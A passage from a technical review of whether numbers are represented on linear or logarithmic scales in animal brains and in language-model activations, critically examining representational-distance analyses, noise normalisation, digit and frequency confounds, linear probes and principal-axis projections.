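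Dehaene replied that this confuses what the brain represents with how it represents it. A computer stores numbers in binary, but that does not change the results of its arithmetic. Similarly, a brain that stores log n need not subtract logarithms when it subtracts numbers, and a simple neural network that Dehaene simulated could pass the pigeons' test with either a linear or a logarithmic number line. The experiment is good evidence against direct subtraction of logarithms, but it leaves open whether the pigeons stored numbers linearly or converted them from another scale to subtract them.

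### Distances in units of noise

An RDM of the mean positions would separate the two accounts immediately, because their raw distances differ. Dividing the distances by the noise can remove this difference. On the linear line, a short step dn at n is dn/(σn) in units of noise. Adding up these steps from a to b gives

∫ dn/(σn) = log(b/a)/σ

On the logarithmic line, the distance from a to b is log(b/a). Dividing it by the constant noise σ gives the same result as on the linear line, so the two noise-normalised RDMs are identical for every set of numbers.

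The calculation is an example of a standard procedure called the variance-stabilising transformation. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe it for neurons whose variability depends on their average response. The researcher rescales each response so that the noise is about the same size everywhere. When the noise is proportional to the response, the rescaled response is the logarithm of the original. A perfect logarithmic match in such an RDM would still imply a straight line, as before, but only in the rescaled space, so the original scale could be linear.

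The usual Mahalanobis distance does not have this effect, because it uses one noise covariance matrix for all stimuli. In this example, it divides every distance by the same amount, so the linear scale remains linear. A third option is to divide each distance by the square root of the two numbers' mean noise variance. The table shows what each method does to a linear code with proportional noise for the four numbers from the earlier examples, with the distance from 1 to 10 set to 1.

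| Method | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1000 | 1–100 | 10–1000 | 1–1000 | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noise estimate for all numbers | 1 | 10 | 100 | 11 | 110 | 111 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Average noise of each pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Noise added up step by step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The correlations compare each set of distances with those from the logarithmic model. If the distances on a linear scale with proportional noise are divided by the average noise of each pair, they depend only on the ratio of the two numbers, but they level off almost at once as that ratio grows. Distances in a narrowly tuned place code follow a similar pattern, so a researcher could mistake one format for the other.

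Kriegeskorte and Wei write that the best way to handle noise that varies with the stimulus remains unresolved. Researchers studying a language model have its activations, so they can avoid the problem by using raw distances. Noise-normalised distances are more useful for predicting which numbers a system can tell apart but less informative about the scale.

### Neurons that represent number

Recordings from monkeys offered more direct evidence. For *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, Nieder and Miller (2003) trained two monkeys to view a display of dots, remember the number of dots over a one-second delay, and release a lever when a later display had the same number. Of the 352 prefrontal neurons they recorded, 131 were tuned to one of the numbers from 1 to 5 while the monkey viewed the first display, and 111 were during the delay. Together, the tuned neurons form a place code.

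A logarithmic number line with constant noise should produce curves that are symmetric and equally wide on a logarithmic axis. A linear number line with proportional noise should produce curves that are symmetric on a linear axis and widen as the number grows. Nieder and Miller plotted the data on four scales and fitted a symmetric bell curve on each. The table gives the average share of variance that the bell curves explained.

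| Data | Linear | Square root | Cube root | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys' choices | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Neurons, first display | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Neurons, delay | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Every compressed scale fitted significantly better than the linear one, and the curves had nearly constant width on the logarithmic scale. Dehaene (2003) took these results as support for a logarithmic number line in his commentary *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law*, but noted that a power function fitted only slightly worse. The numbers 1 to 5 cover too narrow a range to separate the compressed scales. The point halfway between 1 and 5 is 2.24 on the logarithmic scale, 2.49 on the cube-root and 2.62 on the square-root, and no whole number lies between these values.

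Dehaene reports a deeper objection from Gallistel. Each neuron might act as an ideal detector that reads a linear number line whose noise grows in proportion to the number. Its response would then depend on the ratio between the displayed number and its preferred number, so its tuning curve would match those that seem to support the logarithmic account. Dehaene answered that this postulates a further linear representation behind the one in the recordings, and that the same argument could be repeated indefinitely. A logarithmic scale also gives the most compact description of the neurons themselves.

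That answer is a reasonable account of how these neurons respond, but it does not rule out a linear stage earlier in the brain. Dehaene therefore suggested another test, which was to check whether fewer neurons prefer large numbers, as they should if preferred numbers are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Later recordings with 1 to 30 dots showed this pattern.

Evidence for tuned units also comes from people. *Visual adaptation reveals multichannel coding for numerosity* (2023) reports that after looking at 50 dots for a while, people underestimate smaller numbers and overestimate larger ones. Fatigue in units tuned to numbers near 50 would produce this effect, whereas the usual alternative, a code with two opposing channels, predicts a shift in only one direction. *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* links tuned neurons to behaviour in monkeys. The neurons'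 activity reflected how many hand movements a monkey was about to make, even when that was too many or too few.

Other neurons represent number in a different format. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt describe recordings from parietal neurons. As the number of dots rose from 2 to 32, 14 of the neurons fired steadily more and 17 steadily less. The monkeys only had to move their eyes to a target and did not need to judge the number. The responses depended on the number even when the researchers controlled for the size, density and colour of the dots.

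The recordings did not strongly favour a linear or a logarithmic scale. The authors suggest that these neurons may supply the input to neurons tuned to particular numbers. Similarly, in Dehaene and Changeux's model, some units sum the objects in view, and their output drives units that each respond most to a particular number.

If the firing rate of each of the 31 steadily changing neurons were exactly a constant plus a multiple of log n, their joint response would be a scalar logarithm, whereas the tuned neurons form a place code. Distances in either population could still increase with the ratio of two numbers, as the place-code calculation showed. The brain of a single species therefore contains different formats for the same quantity, possibly as successive stages of one computation.

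### Spread across sentences in language models

In a language model, researchers can measure the position of a number's representation and its variability separately. Cacioli did so in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (April 2026), using data from the earlier study of Weber's law. The data covered 26 numbers from 1 to 1000, each placed in five carrier sentences, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base. For each number n, Cacioli measured how far the five representations lay from their average, then fitted this spread with n^α. Proportional noise corresponds to α = 1 and constant noise to α = 0.

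Cacioli had registered the hypotheses in advance, including one that the spread would grow with magnitude, but it fell in all three models. The table gives the average exponents over layers 16 to 31. The main axis is the direction along which the average representations of the 26 numbers vary most.

| Model | Along the main axis | All dimensions | All dimensions, sentence effects removed |
|---|---|---|---|
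| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −0.189 | −0.046 | −0.009 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −0.210 | −0.042 | −0.007 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | −0.085 | −0.031 | −0.005 |

An exponent of −0.189 means that the fitted spread falls by about 73% from 1 to 1000. If the noise were proportional to the number, the spread would grow 1,000-fold. Over all dimensions, the fitted spread in the same model falls by 27%, or by 6% after subtracting each sentence's average effect across the 26 numbers.

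The exponent was negative in all 48 combinations of model and layer. Cacioli puts the probability of this below 10⁻¹⁴ if the signs were random and independent. The signs are not independent, because each layer builds on the output of the one before it and two of the models are closely related, so the consistency is still informative but much less than that probability implies.

The spread is only a proxy for noise, because it comes from differences between the sentences. Five sentences per number also give an imprecise estimate. The spread correlated strongly with how often a number occurs in text (Spearman correlation of about 0.84). Cacioli attributes this to common numbers appearing in more varied contexts, which makes their representations depend more on the surrounding words. Small numbers are usually more common, so the effects of frequency and magnitude are difficult to separate.

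If we accept the proxy, the result counts against Gallistel and Gelman's account as a description of these three models, because that account requires the spread to grow in proportion to the number. The result doesn't show whether the account is right about animals. It also only partly supports the logarithmic line with constant noise, which predicts an exponent of 0. The exponents over all dimensions are close to 0, particularly after the correction for sentences, but those along the main axis are not. Because the study measured spread, the evidence that the scale is logarithmic still has to come from the distances between the average representations.

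Cacioli interprets the result in terms of efficient coding, the idea that a system with limited capacity represents common values more precisely. On this view, the frequencies of numbers in text are enough to produce logarithmic distances, but proportional noise also requires a biological limit that language models lack, such as the energy neurons need to fire. Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that in an efficient code, the smallest detectable change is inversely proportional to how often a value occurs. With constant noise, this gives a logarithmic scale only if frequency falls as 1/n. However, Cacioli estimates that the frequency of numbers in training text falls as n^−0.77, which predicts a scale of n^0.23 rather than a logarithmic one.

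The falling spread would also change the thresholds. If the main axis were exactly logarithmic and the spread along it limited which numbers Llama-3-8B-Instruct could distinguish, the smallest detectable change would grow as n^0.81. Between 10 and 1000, that change would increase about 42-fold, compared with 100-fold under Weber's law.

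## The measured distances between numbers in language models

Cacioli had already measured the distances between the representations of different numbers in the Weber's law study of March 2026. Those distances cannot be determined from how much each number's representations vary across sentences.

Earlier measurements covered too narrow a range to identify a scale. *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) examined the numbers 1 to 9 in six small models, including BERT and GPT-2. On average, the similarity between two numbers fell almost linearly as the difference between them grew. The researchers then arranged the nine numbers along one line to best reproduce the distances. The numbers' positions on this line had an average correlation of only 0.56 with their logarithms, although GPT-2 reached 0.83 when it read digits instead of words. The numbers 2 and 9 were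 the most out of place.

### The March 2026 comparison

Cacioli registered the main hypotheses in advance and tested them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli later added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as an exploratory third model. All three have seven to eight billion parameters and were trained further to follow instructions.

Each model read 26 numbers from 1 to 1000 in five carrier sentences, such as "The number [N] is a quantity". Cacioli recorded the activations at the number itself, or at its last token if the model splits the number into several tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). Averaging over the five sentences gave one representation per number at each layer, and so 325 distances. Cacioli calculated both cosine and Euclidean distances and fitted three models to each set:

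- **Linear:** d = a + b|n₁ − n₂|
- **Logarithmic:** d = a + b|log n₁ − log n₂|
- **Power:** d = a + b|n₁^β − n₂^β|, where β is the Stevens exponent

The intercept a and slope b were free parameters in every model, and the power model also had a free parameter β. A layer counted as logarithmic only if the logarithmic RDM had a higher Spearman correlation with the measured distances than the linear one, in a permutation test, and the logarithmic fit had a lower AIC, a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters.

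The same procedure covered 19 durations, from one second to a year, and 14 lengths, from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Two registered language models, three kinds of quantity and the last 16 layers of each language model gave 96 comparisons. The logarithmic model fit better than the linear one in all of them, with both distance measures.

For numbers in Llama, the Spearman correlation was 0.93–0.96 with the logarithmic model and 0.51–0.69 with the linear one. At the best layers, the logarithmic model explained 83–88% of the variance in the cosine distances and the linear model 14–32%. The fitted exponent was about 0.01. Llama's base version, which had no instruction training, gave much the same result, so the pattern arises during the initial training on text. In Qwen, the logarithmic model also fitted better than the linear one at every layer in the main range, but it explained at most 54%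 of the variance except at the final layer.

These measurements are good evidence against a linear scale as the main structure in the distances. On a linear scale, 700 would be about 33 times as far from 1000 as 1 is from 10, and the linear model would explain nearly all the variance instead of less than a third. A linear scale could still occupy a few directions that contribute little to the distances.

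The 96 comparisons are really six results, one for each model and kind of quantity, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. The agreement between cosine and Euclidean distance is not independent confirmation, because the two measures put every pair in the same order if all the representations have the same length.

Cacioli acknowledges that other smooth compressive scales would score about as well as a logarithmic one, and says the claim is about distances and is "not that the model encodes magnitude as a scalar logarithm".

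### Durations and lengths

Two thirds of the 96 comparisons concern durations and lengths, which have a confound that plain numbers lack. Cacioli wrote them in natural units, with short durations in seconds and long ones in days or months, so the unit changes with the magnitude. If the 14 lengths were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with half in metres and half in kilometres, a model that distinguished only the two units would have a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the logarithmic model. That is higher than the lowest correlation in the study, 0.68.

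One of Cacioli's controls suggests that units strongly affect the measured distances. Two different magnitudes in the same unit were closer together than the same magnitude in two units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes". Cacioli had registered a plan to repeat the analysis in a single unit if this happened, but did not do so. The results for durations and lengths therefore add little to those for numbers.

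Durations also fitted the logarithm less closely. The power model had the lowest AIC at nine of Llama's 16 layers and four of Mistral's.

### Logarithmic distances and the models' answers

If the models compared numbers on a logarithmic scale, their accuracy should depend on the ratio between the numbers. Cacioli tested this with questions that mixed formats, such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" was larger. The table includes each model's Weber fraction, which is usually between 0.10 and 0.25 for people.

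| Model | Accuracy | Weber fraction | Better predictor of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 78.5% | 0.20 | Ratio |
| Mistral | 74.8% | 0.53 | Absolute difference |
| Qwen | 83.9% | 0.18 | Ratio |

The fractions for Llama and Qwen fall within the human range but are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and from 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen.

Llama's accuracy also changed much less with the ratio than Weber's law predicts. It was 75.2% when one quantity was 5% larger than the other and 89.2% when one was three times the other. On a logarithmic scale with constant noise, a Weber fraction of 0.20 would give about 57% for the smaller ratio and practically 100% for the larger. Some of Llama's errors probably had causes unrelated to the ratio, such as misreading "three dozen" or a bias toward the first answer.

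Llama and Mistral performed at chance when comparing durations or lengths, with accuracies between 47% and 50%. Cacioli concludes that logarithmic distances do not guarantee that a model can compare magnitudes. The conclusion is reasonable in general, but this experiment is weak evidence for it, because comparing "1 year" with "200 days" also requires converting units.

Another apparent failure was probably due to the prompt. Mistral scored 50% when it had to choose the larger of two numbers written in digits, always choosing the answer in the same position, and Cacioli infers that it lacks a working route from its number representations to its answers. However, both models scored above 97% on the digit comparisons in the study's patching experiment. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), the follow-up to the Weber's law study, reports that Mistral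 got at least 99.9% of such comparisons right.

### The choice of numbers

The 26 numbers were 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 100, and 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1000. Sixteen of them end in 0. A code for the last digit gives these 16 the same representation, so the 120 pairs they form, 37% of the 325 total, cannot be used to detect such a code.

The ten numbers that do not end in 0 are the smallest in the set, apart from 10. A last-digit code therefore spreads out the small numbers and places nearly all the large ones together, which resembles logarithmic compression. To show how much this matters, the table gives the Pearson correlations that simple codes would have with the two models on the study's 325 pairs.

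| What the distances depend on | Logarithmic model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the last digits differ | 0.36 | −0.19 |
| The difference in the number of digits | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A scale that is linear between 1, 10, 100 and 1000, with equal steps between them | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| A logarithmic scale | 1 | 0.60 |

The logarithmic model fits all these codes better than the linear one does, even though the first code treats digits as arbitrary symbols and contains no magnitude, and the second cannot distinguish 10 from 90. If the distances were a mixture of these two codes in the best proportion, the logarithmic model would explain 66% of their variance. The lowest figure Cacioli gives for the 96 comparisons is 68%, but the paper's abstract gives 0.68 as the lowest Spearman correlation, so one of the two may be a mistake.

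A last-digit code is a realistic possibility, particularly in Mistral, which gives each digit its own token. Cacioli read the activations at the last token, which in Mistral was "0" for 16 of the 26 numbers. Those activations must carry some information about that token, at least in the early layers.

Digits cannot explain the whole result, however. In Llama, the logarithmic model explained more variance than the mixture allows. Cacioli also separated the contributions of magnitude and number of digits, and found that the logarithm of the number accounted for 55–63% of the variance in the distances and the number of digits for 8–15%. This control, the study's best, shows that distances also vary with magnitude among numbers with the same number of digits. It does not show that the variation is logarithmic, because the analysis tested no other scale.

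The controls for tokens are less informative. Restricting the analysis to numbers that form a single token changed the explained variance by only 0.006, but 25 of the 26 numbers were already single tokens in Llama. In another control, the distances depended on the number in the sentence rather than the words around it. This rules out the carrier sentences, but not the digits, as the source of the pattern.

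The set's uneven spacing also undermines a test of how closely neighbouring numbers are packed. Cacioli predicted that "precision", defined as 1 divided by the distance between neighbours in the set, would fall as the numbers grew, meaning that neighbours would move apart. They did so in Llama at 31 of 33 layers, but not in Mistral or Qwen. But on a logarithmic scale, the gaps in this set hardly change with magnitude (the Spearman correlation is 0.09, compared with 0.96 on a linear scale). The result in Llama is therefore not evidence for a logarithmic scale, nor are the results in Mistral and Qwen evidence against one.

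### The exponent and the test for circles

A power function with an exponent of 0.01 is nearly logarithmic. The step from 100 to 1000 is about 5% longer than the step from 1 to 10, and the two steps would be equal on a logarithmic scale. Cacioli compares this exponent with Stevens exponents for human senses, which range from 0.33 for brightness to 3.5 for electric shock, and suggests that the models compress magnitude more because they lack biological limits.

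It is suspicious that the fitted exponent was 0.01 for all the different models. The power model's formula gives the same distance for every pair when the exponent is 0, so a programmer might restrict the search to values slightly above zero. If the best exponent were negative, the search would return the smallest value allowed. A negative exponent describes a scale that compresses large numbers more than a logarithm does. With an exponent of −0.2, for example, the step from 100 to 1000 is 40% as long as the step from 1 to 10.

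The paper does not report the range of exponents it searched, so it is unclear whether 0.01 is an estimate or the lower bound of the search. Cacioli has made the analysis code public, and refitting the distances with negative exponents allowed would settle the question. Either way, the result counts against a square-root or cube-root scale, whose exponents are far above 0.01, but it cannot show that the compression is no stronger than logarithmic.

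Cacioli also planned to test for periodic structure, such as the circles in a helical code, only if the three models explained less than 20% of the variance at most layers. They explained more than that at every layer, so Cacioli did not run the test. Cacioli took this to mean that there was no evidence of periodic structure left to explain.

The threshold was much too low for this purpose, because a model can explain most of the variance in the distances while a circle contributes the rest. At Llama's best layers, 12–17% of the variance remained unexplained. Noise is unlikely to account for all of it, because the distances were consistent across the carrier sentences (an intraclass correlation of at least 0.95, where 1 means perfect agreement). A circle can be present even when no variance is unexplained, as in the earlier example with 1, 10, 100 and 1000, where a helix with one turn per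 decade matched the logarithmic model perfectly.

Running the periodicity test on the existing data would help only partly. A circle with a period of 10 would separate the numbers below 10, but the other 120 pairs are multiples of 10, which all end in 0. Neither the circle nor a code that treats the last digits as unrelated symbols would affect the distances in those pairs.

### Magnitude and word frequency

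Cacioli based the estimate that a number's frequency falls as n^−0.77 on about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1000 in 500,000 web documents. Taking logarithms gives

log f(n) = constant − 0.77 log n

The difference in log frequency between two numbers is 0.77 times the difference in their log magnitudes. If this relationship held exactly, an RDM for log frequency would be the logarithmic RDM multiplied by 0.77, and both would correlate equally with any other RDM. A model that arranged words by how common they are could produce the logarithmic pattern without representing magnitude.

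Frequency affects similarity in other models. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), research on BERT found that rare words occupy less varied regions of activation space than common words, which distorts similarity measures. In Cacioli's data, a number's frequency predicts the spread of its representations.

To test the alternative, Cacioli chose 26 nouns with frequencies similar to those of the numbers (Spearman correlation 0.89). The nouns' distances correlated with a table of their meanings at 0.41–0.66, but with a table of their frequency ranks at only 0.04–0.17.

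Ranks are an adequate measure of frequency for the study's numbers, which are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If frequency follows the power law, the differences between their ranks have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the differences between their log frequencies. Nouns with matching frequencies should give a similar result. Across a whole vocabulary, however, differences in rank can be a poor guide to differences in frequency. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) gives the example of the most frequent and third most frequent words, which are two ranks apart but differ by 2.3 billion occurrences.

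The control shows that frequency alone does not arrange ordinary words into a logarithmic pattern, which makes it less likely that frequency is the whole explanation for numbers. But nouns differ in meaning in many ways, and those differences could hide a modest effect of frequency. Numbers differ in meaning in far fewer ways, so frequency might account for a larger share of the distances between them.

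A more direct control would use numbers whose frequencies depart from the power law. People write 100 much more often than 97, although the two are almost equal in size. If frequency determined the distances, 97 would lie closer to other less common numbers than to 100. Cacioli had the counts needed to add a frequency term to the analysis of digits and magnitude, but did not report such a test.

Frequency could also be the reason that a model represents magnitude logarithmically, as in Cacioli's efficient-coding account. Frequency would then be a cause of the magnitude scale rather than an alternative to it. However, the fitted exponent of about 0.01 is well below the 0.23 that the account predicts. Cacioli acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and that establishing a cause would require training models on text with different number frequencies.

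### Scales with steps and bends

The study compared only linear, logarithmic and power scales, not splines (flexible smooth curves) or piecewise scales (which follow different rules in different ranges). The decimal system provides a theoretical motivation for splines or piecewise scales, although Cacioli argues that efficient coding does not.

The third code in the table above, for example, uses a piecewise linear scale whose slope changes at 10 and 100, where numbers gain a digit. With a correlation of 0.98, it would be very hard to distinguish from a logarithmic scale using these 26 numbers. The two scales differ most between powers of ten. The point halfway between 100 and 1000 is 316 on the logarithmic scale and 550 on the piecewise one, and the only numbers in the set between 100 and 1000 are 150, 200, 300, 500 and 700.

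The origin of the scale is another assumption, and results for years show that it can matter. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yang and colleagues asked language models to judge how similar pairs of years were. Larger models' judgments compressed time logarithmically with distance from a single reference year. Similarly, the curve of years in GPT-2 was logarithmic in the number of years before 2019. An analysis that tried only the logarithm of the year number would have missed both patterns.

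In a follow-up, Cacioli found that the distances depart from a smooth scale where the number of digits changes. He tested six models, including the three from the March study, on every whole number from 4 to 20 and on 13 numbers from 70 to 130. He compared a logarithmic RDM with one that added a fixed amount to the distance between any two numbers with different digit counts. The second RDM fitted better at every layer in the main range of all six models, at both the 10 and 100 boundaries.

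Adding the step to the logarithm made only a small difference around 10. At the best layers, the Spearman correlation was 0.60–0.93 for the plain logarithm and 0.70–0.96 with the step. The difference was much larger around 100, as the table shows.

| Model | Plain logarithm | Logarithm with a step at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.26 | 0.39 |
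| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.32 |

Between 70 and 130, a linear scale would not do much better than the plain logarithm, because the two are nearly the same over such a narrow range. The low scores therefore suggest that any smooth function of magnitude explains little of the order of the distances there. A correlation of 0.93–0.96 over the range from 1 to 1000 describes the coarse arrangement of numbers in Llama, but is little evidence of how neighbouring numbers are arranged.

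The step appears to come from the written form of the numbers. Adding a step at 15 made the fit worse in all six models, and a step at 150 improved it only slightly. In Llama, 9 and 10 are each a single token, but the distance between them was still unusually large, so the effect does not require a change in the number of tokens.

The number of digits is only one aspect of written form. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) measures another, edit distance, which is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into another. The edit distance between 100 and 200 is 1, and between 199 and 200 it is 3.

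Six language models rated the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. These ratings are the models' stated judgments, not distances between their activations, but they avoid the bias towards round numbers. On average, magnitude alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Replacing the logarithmic measure of magnitude with a linear one reduced the combined figure to 57%.

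Edit distance still mattered when the prompt marked the numbers as integers, although its share fell to 16%. Edit distance also affected decisions. Marjieh and colleagues asked models which of two test tubes had a concentration closer to a target. In one problem, the target was 785 parts per million and the choices were 685 and 791. On three-digit problems like this, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly chose the number with more matching digits 37% of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did.

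Cacioli states in the March paper that its controls for digits, tokens and frequency address this mixture of magnitude and spelling. They address only part of it, because numbers with the same number of digits can be spelled very differently. The March stimuli are also poorly suited to testing edit distance, since many of the larger numbers differ only in their first digit.

The measure of magnitude that Marjieh and colleagues used is not the logarithmic distance in Cacioli's RDM either. Apart from a small correction that allows them to include zero, it is

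d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

which equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. It depends only on the ratio, but it levels off quickly, at 0.5 for a twofold difference, 0.9 for a tenfold difference and 0.99 for a hundredfold one. Distances along a scalar logarithm would double between the last two. The levelling off is closer to what a narrowly tuned place code would produce, but Marjieh and colleagues did not compare their measure with a plain logarithmic distance, so their results do not show which fits better.

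## What probes, projections and features show about the same numbers

Cacioli's measurements show that several language models arrange numbers roughly by the ratio between them. Other researchers have studied the same kind of activations with linear probes, projections onto one axis, Fourier analysis and sparse autoencoders. They describe the encoding as linear, logarithmic, digit by digit or sinusoidal. Most of these descriptions are compatible, because each method detects a different part of the representation.

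### Why a probe can fit 26 numbers perfectly

As the four-number example showed, a linear probe can fit any targets when there are few numbers and many dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 units, a probe w · x + b has 4,097 adjustable values, but the 26 numbers in the Weber's law study give only 26 equations. The probe could therefore fit the logarithms, the numbers themselves or 26 random values with no error, unless one representation is an exact weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to 1. So the perfect fit that Cacioli reports is no evidence about the scale.

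Probes can overfit even with thousands of training examples. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) trained probes on 4,000 numbers from web text to predict each number's order of magnitude, then tested them on 1,000 others. In Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, the probes explained more than 93% of the variance in the training data but at best 54–69% in the test data. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.99 in training and −2.92 in testing, much worse than always guessing the average. A layer of that model has 3,584 dimensions, so a probe with no penalty on its weights would explain about 90% of the variance in 4,000 random labels.

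Testing a probe on new numbers shows whether it has memorised its targets but does not identify the scale, because probes can read many different functions of n from the same bent curve.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, built a method around this fact. Instead of choosing a target such as log *n* in advance, the method searches for every function f that a linear probe can read. It minimises the average of

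(f(z) − w · x − b)²

where z is the quantity, while holding the variance of f at 1 and penalising functions that wiggle. Modell applied it to the release dates of about 29,500 songs, films and books in Llama 2-7B. The most readable function was close to the date itself, but several others were readable too, and together they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. An ordinary probe for the date would have succeeded and missed all the others.

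The same method could test for a scalar logarithm. If the representation contained only a scalar logarithm, the only readable function would be log *n*, shifted or rescaled, whereas a thermometer code with many thresholds would allow many functions. Modell estimates that large models may require tens of thousands of examples, so 26 numbers would not be enough.

### Linear probes for a logarithm

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024), the best-known probing study, used ridge regression to read numbers from the activations of Llama-2 and Mistral-7B on 9,000 addition questions. The probe predicted log₂(x) rather than x, because the numbers had between 2 and 10 digits and a regression on such a wide range would have been unstable. "Linearly" in the title means that the probe is a linear function of the activations, not that the numbers lie on a linear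 scale.

Marjieh and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues as evidence of linear encoding in arithmetic and contrast it with their own logarithmic pattern. The two results do not conflict, because Zhu and colleagues' probe was trained to predict logarithms.

The study's high correlations are also less impressive than they look, because the number of digits alone explains about 99% of the variance in log₂(x) when each length from 2 to 10 digits is equally common, as it was here. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe's predictions formed horizontal bands for numbers of the same length, so they mostly reflected length. By layer 10, they followed the actual values closely.

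A control confirmed that the activations contain more information about a number than how many digits it has. Zhu and colleagues trained probes to predict a random number that had as many digits as the numbers in the question but did not appear in it, and these probes did worse than the original ones. The original probes were still imprecise, with fewer than half of their predictions within 1% of the true number at any layer. A small nonlinear network did no better than the linear probe.

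In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) also used linear regression to predict the log₂ magnitudes of numbers in ordinary and scientific notation. On questions that followed a fixed template, a probe of Mistral-7B explained more than 99.8% of the variance, with a median error of 2.3%. On text from scientific papers, it explained 51%, with a median error of 19%.

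Part of the template result depended on notation. A probe trained only on ordinary notation explained 56% of the variance for numbers in scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% for ordinary numbers. A probe trained on both worked well for both. The two notations therefore share a readable direction, but a probe trained on only one also relies on cues that do not transfer.

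Even a perfect probe for the logarithm says little about the RDM. If w · x increases exactly with log *n*, the distance between the representations of a and b must be at least

|log a − log b| / ‖w‖

because no vector can have a projection longer than itself. The probe sets this minimum for every pair and leaves everything perpendicular to w undetermined. A scalar logarithm would meet the bound exactly, while a layer with much additional structure would exceed it by different amounts for different pairs.

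A logarithm read from a model's activations may also be too coarse for comparing numbers. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, Yuchi and colleagues could not reliably tell from the predicted magnitudes which was larger. A classifier trained on the activations at the end of the question did better, choosing the larger number in 94–99% of all pairs in seven open models. The models themselves answered only 50–70% of the questions correctly, so they often failed to use information that their activations contained.

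### The main axis of variation

A projection reduces each representation to its position along one direction. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing the direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the representations vary most, without using the numbers. Partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction whose projections have the highest covariance with a target, in this case the raw number.

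The researchers grouped numbers around successive powers of ten, averaged the positions in each group, and fitted the step from group i to group i + 1 with αβ^i, where β is their scaling index. The index is 1 on a logarithmic scale, where all the steps are equal, and 10 on a linear scale, where each step is ten times as long as the one before.

On a scale of n^b, where b is the Stevens exponent, each tenfold increase in n makes the next step 10^b times as long. The index β is that factor, so β = 10^b and b = log₁₀ β. The table gives the published indices and the exponents they imply.

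| Model | PCA index | Implied exponent | PLS index | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | −0.27 | 4.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | −0.24 | 1.15 | 0.06 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | −0.08 | 2.62 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 0.02 | 14.87 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 0.12 | 1.93 | 0.29 |

Three models compress large numbers more than a logarithm does under PCA, but none does under PLS. Mistral's scale appears slightly steeper than linear under PLS, although that index is very uncertain (standard deviation 8.28).

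The PLS direction is proportional to the sum of (n − n̄)x over all the numbers, where n̄ is their mean. For 1, 10, 100 and 1000, the weights n − n̄ are about −277, −268, −178 and 722, so the direction points mostly from the smaller numbers towards 1000, which lengthens the last step. In the three-unit thermometer code from the earlier examples, the first and last steps along the main axis are equal and the middle one is longer, so the best-fitting PCA index is 1. Along the PLS direction, the steps are in the ratio 277 : 545 : 722, and the index is about 1.5.

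Variation unrelated to magnitude makes the difference larger. If each number had only its own separate dimension, its position on the PLS axis would be exactly n − n̄. The index would be 10, as on a linear scale, even though all the numbers would be equally far apart. Prompt-specific noise in a space with thousands of dimensions has a similar effect, unless the researcher measures the positions of numbers not used to choose the direction.

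For a noiseless scalar logarithm, PCA and PLS would both give an index of 1, because the points vary in only one direction. The gap in the table therefore shows that the representations also vary in other directions, either because the code is curved or because the prompts add noise. The comparison is imperfect because AlQuabeh and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each method. These layers were far apart for Pythia (8 and 1) but adjacent for GPT-2 Large (18 and 17), where the index still doubled between methods.

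AlQuabeh and colleagues prefer the PCA results because PCA does not fit the positions to a target. That is a good reason, but the main axis accounted for only 31–60% of the variance, and so for the same share of the average squared distance between representations, while an RDM also includes the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the positions along the main axis only weakly followed the order of the numbers (a Spearman correlation of 0.41, compared with at least 0.93 in the other models), so that model's PCA index means little.

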